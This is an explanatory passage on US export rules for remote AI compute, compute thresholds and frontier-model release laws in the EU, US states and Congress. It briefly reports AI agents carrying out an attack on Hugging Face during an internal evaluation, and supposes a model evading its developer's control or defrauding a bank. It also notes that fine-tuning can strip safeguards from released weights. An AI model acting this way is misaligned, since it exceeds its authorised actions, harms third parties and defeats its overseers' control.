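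Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Days earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS instead issued a policy statement warning that training a model for a Chinese company was a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the administration later applied many of the rule's conditions case by case. But no general limit replaced the rule's caps, and data centers in countries such as Singapore expanded, as Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* recounts.

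Congress has tried to give BIS clearer authority over the rental of computing power. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. According to SoftwareSeni's *The AI Overwatch Act and Remote Access Security Act*, a revised version passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, after a unanimous committee vote. Two Republicans and two Democrats back the Senate version, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

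The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). Tan describes this as redefining exports, but Timewell says the bill leaves the definition alone and adds remote access as a separate category. Either way, the bill would apply to data centers in the United States as well as abroad, and BIS would still have to write the restrictions. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

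### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. In its announcement, BIS credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

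The main new provision, section 744.24, covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Anyone who sends these items to a foreign data center needs a license if they know that the data center gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Restricted-country companies are those from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and their foreign subsidiaries. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions do not apply.

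Suppose a server maker in Taiwan receives an order from a Malaysian data center. The server maker has to obtain evidence that the data center checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a forbidden use. The server maker must then resolve the doubt or get a license before it ships.

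The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the license requirement can apply if the data center's customer is a Singaporean company that uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. A supplier may therefore have to investigate its customer's customers and their clients.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data center that has served only local banks starts renting large amounts of capacity to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a license even though the chips don't move. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn buyers about this. Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19) to obtain a license if they want to continue.

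The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The data center must provide the computing power only for this purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify. ByteDance could therefore rent chips to recommend videos, but not if it also used them to train a chatbot. The same chips can run either system, so BIS would need to know both who the customer was and what it was running.

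### What the threshold counts

National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s, to exceed 12 million TPP. A customer running 757 H100s at 40% of their theoretical speed would need about two years to match the largest known Chinese training run. The threshold therefore affects many customers far too small to train a frontier model. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are about 45 times the threshold.

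The rule counts access at one data center or across "linked data centers", which are separate sites, connected physically or digitally, that share computing resources or workloads as a single pool. BIS now says that an older control, section 744.23(a)(3), requires a license when a restricted-country company is the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of its total computing power.

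The table shows how the two tests apply to a Chinese company that rents H100s from data centers with no other restricted-country customers.

| Chips rented | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? | More than half of the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of 2,000 at one site | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 700 of 2,000 at each of two linked sites | 22.2 million | Yes | No |
| 700 of 2,000 at each of two unlinked sites | 11.1 million at each | No | No |
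| 700 of 1,000 at one site | 11.1 million | No | Yes |

In the third row, the rental falls below the threshold if the sites are separate, for example if the customer runs a different model at each. But if the customer splits one training run between them, the sites share a workload, and BIS could argue that they are linked. If the two operators knew nothing about each other, their defense would be that they had checked their customers properly and did not know of the link.

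The wording restricts training new models more than running finished ones. A company could serve chatbot users from 700 H100s at each of 20 unlinked sites, 14,000 chips in all, without crossing the threshold at any site. Training a single model across those sites would be slow and would probably link them. The new rule also lets BIS respond to such arrangements with an "is informed" notice.

Splitting the contract among several Chinese companies at the same site does not avoid the threshold, because the rule seems to count their access together. Two unrelated start-ups with 400 H100s each would jointly exceed it.

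### Five countries, the Emirates and the foundries

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips and servers going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. This requirement depends on the destination, so shipping H200s to a Malaysian hospital for its own research requires a license even if the hospital has no Chinese customers. BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators, according to National Law Review (2026). BIS may add more countries.

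A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States does not need this license, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the products, quantities and parties involved. American cloud companies in Malaysia therefore have an advantage over local ones. They still need a license under section 744.24 if they provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

Under a separate provision, chip shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a license unless every party to the transaction is on a list of preapproved entities. This gives BIS more control over who receives the chips than an exemption for the whole country would.

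The foundry provisions cover another route, in which a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and a foreign factory makes it. Chip factories and packaging firms already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was controlled. The new rule removes two ways to overcome that presumption for designers from China, the five newly controlled countries and some others. It also requires a license, whatever the destination, when a factory transfers a high-performance AI chip made for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status.

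### Does the statute support the rule?

The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to control exports, reexports and transfers of items within a foreign country. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed new authority to control remote access. BIS now claims much of that authority through the rule, without the new law.

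BIS's best argument is that it is still regulating chips. It has long based license requirements on how a buyer will use a product, and giving a Chinese developer remote access is one possible use. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments. Even before the rule, Tan thought BIS could restrict foreign data centers by attaching conditions to chip licenses.

Chips already abroad are harder to regulate because many went to countries such as Singapore without a license, so BIS has no license conditions to enforce on them. The agency relies instead on its regulations' definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in end use within the same foreign country. A court would have to decide whether a new rental contract changes a chip's end use or is only a service the chip's owner provides, as the 2009 advice implied.

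The rule is legally weakest against an operator that has rented to Chinese customers since 2025 and continues to do so, because that operator has neither shipped a chip nor changed how its chips are used. WilmerHale notes that the text does not identify which prohibition such an operator would breach after the 90 days. The text also does not define "significant" computing power, although BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. Mint mentions possible fines and criminal charges, while Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* describes the consequence as future export restrictions. BIS can refuse a company new chips much more easily than it can prove that continuing an old contract was illegal.

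For some of these operators, BIS could still use the older control, which requires a license for chips exported "for an entity" from a restricted country. The agency now says this phrase has covered a data center's main remote user since 2023, and that companies in violation should report themselves. National Law Review ridicules the idea that such rentals had been illegal all along without anyone noticing.

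A company that BIS tried to punish for past rentals would have a good defense, because American courts generally don't let an agency punish conduct unless its rules gave fair notice that the conduct was forbidden. The company could cite the 2009 advice and the 2025 policy statement, which treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of other forbidden uses. It could also cite BIS's May 2026 guidance, which did not require legitimate data centers to stop using their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

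A direct challenge to the rule would be difficult because the statute exempts it from the usual judicial review. The dispute is more likely to reach a court when BIS tries to fine someone. Nobody appears to have sued as of early December 2026, and most operators have good reason not to, since BIS also decides their license applications. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. Congress could settle the question for the future by passing the Remote Access Security Act, or perhaps through the data-center provisions of the AI Overwatch Act.

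### Reactions and first effects

According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Chinese AI companies tried to secure computing capacity abroad before the rule came out, and Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-center operator from Dubai, gave up a $49 million land deal and its deposit. Mint reports that Damac provides infrastructure for Alibaba's Nvidia computing. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that rents chips to ByteDance, now wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027.

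These decisions suggest that operators expect BIS to enforce the rule, but BIS will have few people to do so. It had eight export control officers worldwide in 2025. Mint reports that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, with new posts in Malaysia and Thailand, and could grow to 65 a year later if Congress provides the money.

Rental is also harder to inspect than hardware. In December 2025, a company allegedly showed an export control officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which it had sent to China. Even when the servers are genuine, BIS needs contracts, invoices and customer records to learn who is using them, and Tan warns that a Chinese user can hide behind shell companies or disguise its location. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which may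 make inspection easier.

Washington has started to use other penalties against evasion. A week after the rule came out, Washington put Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, on a trade blacklist. The Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed denies the allegation. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face measures such as import restrictions.

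China will probably lose less than the estimated 24% of its computing power, because BIS will grant some licenses and some capacity will qualify for the recommender exception. Chinese companies could also turn to data centers in the United States, which the rule doesn't cover, or buy chips legally. The administration approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, Head Topics reports, although Beijing has been reluctant to let the chips in. People in the industry told Mint that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

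Tan also describes a strategic case against cloud controls. The US can surprise China with them only once, and doing so early could speed up China's effort to make its own chips. Chinese companies that rent from American providers may also expose their work to US intelligence agencies, although the companies in question mostly avoided American data centers for that reason. The first objection is more serious, but it gets weaker each year if rental keeps growing as the Institute for Progress expects, because waiting would give Chinese developers more computing power.

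### Limits on domestic developers

Export law cannot restrain an American developer that trains a model in Texas, because the chips have not left the country. Even the Remote Access Security Act would cover only foreign users. Yet much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year.

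In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply, to require developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, as BTW Media's *New U.S. regulations on Cloud Enterprises* recounts. This requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The executive order also required companies to report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

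Under a reporting duty, the government would learn who was training what, which it would need to know before it could enforce a stricter limit. The duty would not slow anyone down by itself, but it could reassure competitors if the government shared enough of what it learned.

A license for large clusters would require a developer or cloud provider to get permission before switching one on. Officials could make the license depend on protection against theft, customer checks or safety tests. Large clusters use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, so violations would be easier to detect than under most AI rules. But the license would also cover companies that only run finished models or do scientific research, and it could protect companies that already have large clusters from competition. It would need new legislation, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not control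 chip sales between American companies.

A cap on training runs would target the race more directly. No developer could use more than, say, 10²⁶ operations to train a model, however many chips it owned. But a breach would be hard to prove. If a developer rented 50,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% of their theoretical speed, which is below the cap, and about 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%, which is above it. The developer might also have used some of the chips to serve customers. The cloud provider's bills would therefore not show whether the developer had exceeded the cap, and an inspector would need detailed records of what ran on the chips. Cloud providers generally say that they don't monitor this, although Tan notes that they have the technical ability.

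A domestic cap would not bind Chinese developers unless both countries agreed to limits that each could verify.

### Why fixed thresholds weaken

Any threshold measured in computing power becomes less accurate as developers learn to do more with the same amount of it. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan describes several efficiency improvements by Chinese companies. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way for a model to relate the parts of a long text to each other using less computation, and other Chinese developers have adopted it.

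If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a cap of 10²⁶ would no longer prevent anyone from training it. A Chinese company can rent 757 H100s and stay just below the November rule's threshold. Training the model on those chips would take more than ten years today, but only about 16 months three years from now.

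As chips improve, more ordinary businesses will exceed a fixed threshold on capacity. It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million TPP but only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The threshold can therefore become too strict for harmless customers while also becoming too loose for dangerous models.

Lawmakers could let an agency revise the compute threshold every year, or apply the rule only to the few largest training runs. The second option would keep up with the frontier, where new dangers will probably appear first. But it would not cover a smaller developer that reached the same capability two years later, when it might be just as dangerous.

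Developers also use increasing amounts of computing power after initial training. They can let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, or run thousands of copies on different parts of a problem. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below a cap of 10²⁶, and then use ten times as many operations to have it solve hard problems. The developer could then train a successor on the best solutions. Whether that breached the cap would depend on whether the law counted the computing power used to produce training data.

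Widespread use of a model may matter as much as its training. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China's manufacturers can gather valuable industrial data by using open models that need little computing power. Controls on training would do little to prevent this. The November rule covers use as well as training, because it is based on how many chips a customer can access, whatever they are used for. But a Chinese company that only wants to run a customer-service chatbot faces the same license requirement as one training a frontier model.

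## Rules on the release of models

Unlike a limit on computing power, a release rule can depend on what a model can do, because the developer can test the model before release. But testing only helps if a bad result has consequences, and most of the release laws in force let the developer decide what those are.

### From a published plan to a license

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday, and tests on Friday show it can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The kind of rule in force determines what an authority can do over the weekend. The table lists the kinds of rule, starting with the weakest.

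| Rule | What an authority can enforce before harm occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Publication and, in some laws, compliance with the plan | California |
| Report incidents | A report of something that has already gone wrong, such as a theft of weights | California; New York from 2027 |
| Give notice | Delivery of the notice | EU notification of very large models |
| Undergo an outside audit | Access for the auditor and a report of the findings | Illinois from 2028 |
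| Meet a duty of care | Sometimes proof of precautions or an injunction | The Senate draft of September 2026 |
| Face suspension | A halt, once officials have shown a danger | The EU |
| Obtain a license | No release until officials are satisfied | In practice, China's filing rules |

A developer's published plan can stop a model's release only if the plan rules out releasing such a model and the law requires the developer to follow it. A duty to report incidents can't stop the release because it applies only after something has gone wrong, although a report about one company's accident can prevent a similar one elsewhere.

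Notice is most useful if the developer must then wait before releasing its model. If it can release the model as soon as it files, the authority has no time to act on the information. American merger law, for example, requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days, during which the government can sue to block the deal.

An audit can check whether a developer follows its own plan, or whether the plan is good enough. An auditor who checks only for compliance will pass a developer that follows a bad plan.

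A duty of care, such as a duty to take reasonable steps against catastrophes, covers dangers that no lawmaker thought of. However, courts mostly apply such duties after an injury. The threat of a lawsuit is also a weaker deterrent for catastrophes than for car accidents, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A regulator can enforce the duty before anyone is harmed if it has the power to demand proof of precautions or ask a court for an injunction.

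Suspension and licensing differ mainly in whether a developer can release a model when the evidence about its safety is unclear. If officials can only suspend a model, the developer may release it until they show that it is dangerous, whereas a license requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough before releasing it. Evidence about new capabilities will often be unclear, so this default may matter more than the exact wording of the safety standard.

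### The EU AI Act

Outside China, the European Commission has the strongest powers in force over model releases. The EU AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the capabilities for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable.

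Developers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also request that a developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act uses the word "request", a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

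The European Commission would still struggle to stop a model's release at a few days' notice. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". An evaluation takes longer than a few days, and the EU AI Act doesn't make developers wait for one before releasing a model. In practice, the Commission will mostly act against models already on the market. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

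### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and they must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and far less for the largest developers.

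A large developer must also follow its own framework. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. If the framework forbids releasing models that help novices make viruses, releasing one would be a violation. But the developer could change the framework the day before the release and would have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

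California began applying two other AI transparency laws in 2026, neither of which limits what a developer can release. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942 deals with watermarks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped the ban in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar ban, SB 1047, in 2024.

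Annual audits under Illinois' SB 315 begin in 2028. An outside auditor will then check what a developer reports about itself, but could miss a model that the developer releases and replaces between audits.

The Trump administration has tried to stop state AI laws. In Utah, a Republican bill requiring safety plans and 15-day incident reports died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A December 2025 executive order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main attempts to override these laws was a statute, so the laws stand unless a statute or court ruling overrides them.

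### China's filing rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. Regulators test models and can delay a launch, so the filing works much like a license.

The tests mainly concern content. Under the technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The listed risks are mostly political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A model that is very good at planning cyberattacks could therefore pass the tests.

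China's rules do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They restrain Chinese developers at home but give foreign rivals little assurance about the dangers that worry them most. They do show that a government can check hundreds of services before launch while its developers keep competing.

### Three federal proposals

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed their own draft. It would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), and the Commerce Secretary could request proof of reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).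 Anthropic followed with a draft bill in October (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger ones | Developers of the most advanced models | Under its June framework, developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year |
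| Trigger for a halt | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Government judges the model unsafe | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | The government, with its exact power undecided | Federal judge in Washington, only at Commerce's request |
| Standard of proof | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing | Not public | Not public |
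| Penalty | Up to $10 million a day for defying a halt, and up to 10 years in prison if willful | Not public | Not public |
| State law | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Overridden | Overridden on much the same subjects |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Anthropic's draft have similar triggers but cover different dangers. Anthropic's draft applies only if the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If a model acting on its own tricked a bank into sending it $2 billion, that would count under the FRONTIER Act but perhaps not under Anthropic's draft. If it stole $2,000 from each of a million people, the FRONTIER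 Act might not apply either, because the damage has to come from a single incident.

The word "imminent" may also restrict the Secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now, even if the disaster would be years away. A court might read the word more narrowly.

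Under the FRONTIER Act, a halt can begin before a judge reviews it. Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days. The order lapses by April 15 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Except for constitutional claims, the developer can go to court only after the final order, and a judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

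The Secretary has to support the order with "adequate evidence" at the hearing, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. Federal rules on suspending government contractors define it as information that supports a reasonable belief, a fairly low standard. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice.

Anthropic's draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first, but the delay could be short because federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

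Both texts would stop other officials from acting on their own. The House bill would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited a different reason, such as export control, could argue that this limit did not apply.

Most of the House bill concerns what developers must do before an emergency. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit of their compliance. They must also register, but the government cannot refuse a registration, so registration is not a license. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for violating the other duties.

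The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, must also hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier judges whether the framework is good enough and reports at least every six months. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The verifier can recommend changes, and the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about them, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice. The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage could pass if its expected benefits exceeded $1 billion, even if only its customers benefited and everyone else bore the damage.

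### The fight over state law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the current floor on state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call. The July bill would override fewer kinds of state law, but the override has no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the sort of laws the bill targets.

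*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the override of state rules does not depend on the new federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states would still be unable to apply their own.

In November, Representative Lori Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Her proposal removes the strongest objection to the override but makes the override harder to apply. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours instead of the bill's 72, but from only half as many companies, someone would have to decide whether the state's law was stricter.

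Industry groups want a single standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, argued that inconsistent state rules impose especially heavy costs on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a better argument against state rules on everyday AI products than against frontier laws, which small businesses rarely have to follow. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law".

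### What happens on January 3

None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House bill was in committee, and Trahan was reworking it. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported at the end of September that the Senate negotiations had stalled. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

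The next Congress looks more favorable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and that Trahan may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz hopes the parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk.

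But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain under divided government.

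### Weights that nobody can recall

A suspension works well against a hosted model but can't recall published weights. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It also covers modified versions of the model. But it does not bind a stranger who has already downloaded the weights and works alone.

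For published weights, then, the rule has to apply before release. Lawmakers could require a license, or they could require the developer to offer the model only as a hosted service at first. If nothing serious went wrong for, say, six months, the developer could then publish the weights. The House bill takes a small step in this direction. Under the bill, releasing weights may count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new public report, but the developer can publish the report and the weights at the same time.

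Pre-release tests also have to be more demanding for open models. Users can remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training, so a test with the safeguards intact is a poor guide to how the model will behave when someone misuses it. Whoever removes the safeguards may have few duties under EU law. Under Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, vastly more than it takes to remove safeguards.

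Developers often defend publication by arguing that similar models are already available. The House bill partly blocks this defense. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. Without this exception, each developer could justify its release by pointing to the previous one. In some cases the defense would still be right, because stopping the tenth equally capable open model achieves little.

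Publishing weights also has benefits. Researchers can examine the model directly, hospitals can run it without sending patient data to anyone else, and no company can cut off users' access. Requiring a license for every open model would sacrifice many of these benefits and add little safety. The case for a license is much stronger for the few models with capabilities that no released model has had.

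### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal evaluation.

The EU AI Act generally applies once a company puts a model on the market, and largely does not cover research and testing before then. China's rules apply only to services offered to the public. California does require large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the developers do these assessments themselves.

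The FRONTIER Act would go much further by letting the Secretary halt a model's development or internal use as well as its release, and by requiring verifiers to examine internal use. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would add disclosures and audits for models that help build their successors.

The bill's revenue test leaves a gap, though. A company that raised $20 billion from investors, spent it on AI and sold nothing would fall below the $50 million revenue threshold, so it would be exempt from the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework. It would still have to report serious incidents and obey an emergency order, but the Secretary would have little information on which to base one. A threshold based on spending alone would close this gap.

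Even if the rules cover models used only inside a company, problems with those models are harder to detect because no customers can report strange behavior. An inspector would need access to records of what the model did and to the people who ran it. Whistleblower protection may matter most here, because only a few employees may know that a dangerous model exists.

### Foreign models

The EU's lower compute threshold gives it more reach over Chinese developers. Their largest training runs use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but well below the 10²⁶ in the American laws and the House bill. The bill would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so they could not respond if foreign developers built dangerous models with less computing power.

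Fines can also be hard to collect. The EU can threaten a foreign company that has customers and assets in Europe, but a Chinese laboratory that only posts free weights online may have neither. The United States would have similar difficulty, although an American website that knowingly kept distributing a suspended model might count as acting together with its developer.

Governments can also block foreign services, and China's rules let regulators order technical measures against foreign AI services that break them. Blocking a hosted chatbot is fairly easy in a country that already filters the internet, but a copy of a model's weights can circulate on a hard drive. Among governments, only the developer's own can stop the weights from being published. China's proposed export license for advanced models could therefore limit the spread of Chinese models more than any American release law, if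 Beijing chose to use it that way.

### Objections

The main practical objection to release rules is that they cause delay. This applies mostly to licensing, since none of the American laws in force makes a developer wait before releasing a model. If every update needed approval, a developer that found a flaw would have to leave the unsafe version running while officials reviewed the fix. Lawmakers could exempt changes that only strengthen safeguards. Delay also does harm when a model could help defenders find security flaws before attackers do, which is a reason to give defenders access first.

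A company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations can also afford an auditor, so compliance costs are unlikely to be a serious obstacle for small firms training at that scale. Such a training run takes about 70 million hours on one H100 at 40% of its theoretical speed, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. A license requirement is more likely to entrench the leading companies, because they have the experts to argue with officials and gain the most if newcomers have to wait for approval. Fixed deadlines for decisions would reduce this advantage.

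Free expression is a more serious legal problem in the United States. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws because it found that they probably forced companies to speak. One required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech, and the other required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children. A developer could argue that a duty to publish its opinion on catastrophic risk is no different. Confidential filing might not solve the problem, since the court blocked the assessments about children even though companies had to show them only to the state.

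The state's best reply is that a theft of weights or the result of a standard test is a fact about a commercial product, and courts give the state much more room to compel people to disclose such facts than to express opinions. A ban on publishing weights would raise a harder question, because American courts have treated source code as speech and are very suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. However, weights are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument, so a court might see publishing them as closer to handing out a tool. The state could more easily defend suspending a hosted model because it attacks computers.

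Finally, governments may lack the expertise to judge frontier models. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on outside evaluators, but the developer would choose and pay them. Anthropic's draft bans payments that depend on the result, yet a developer could still decline to rehire an evaluator that reports problems. Under the House bill, verifiers would lose their license if models they approved proved inadequately protected, but they would also be shielded from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

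Stan reports that Klobuchar wants government experts to help verify and test models. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire those experts. The regulator could instead assign a private verifier to each company and charge the company for it, so developers would still pay for verification but no longer choose who does it.

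## Export law applied to a model: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

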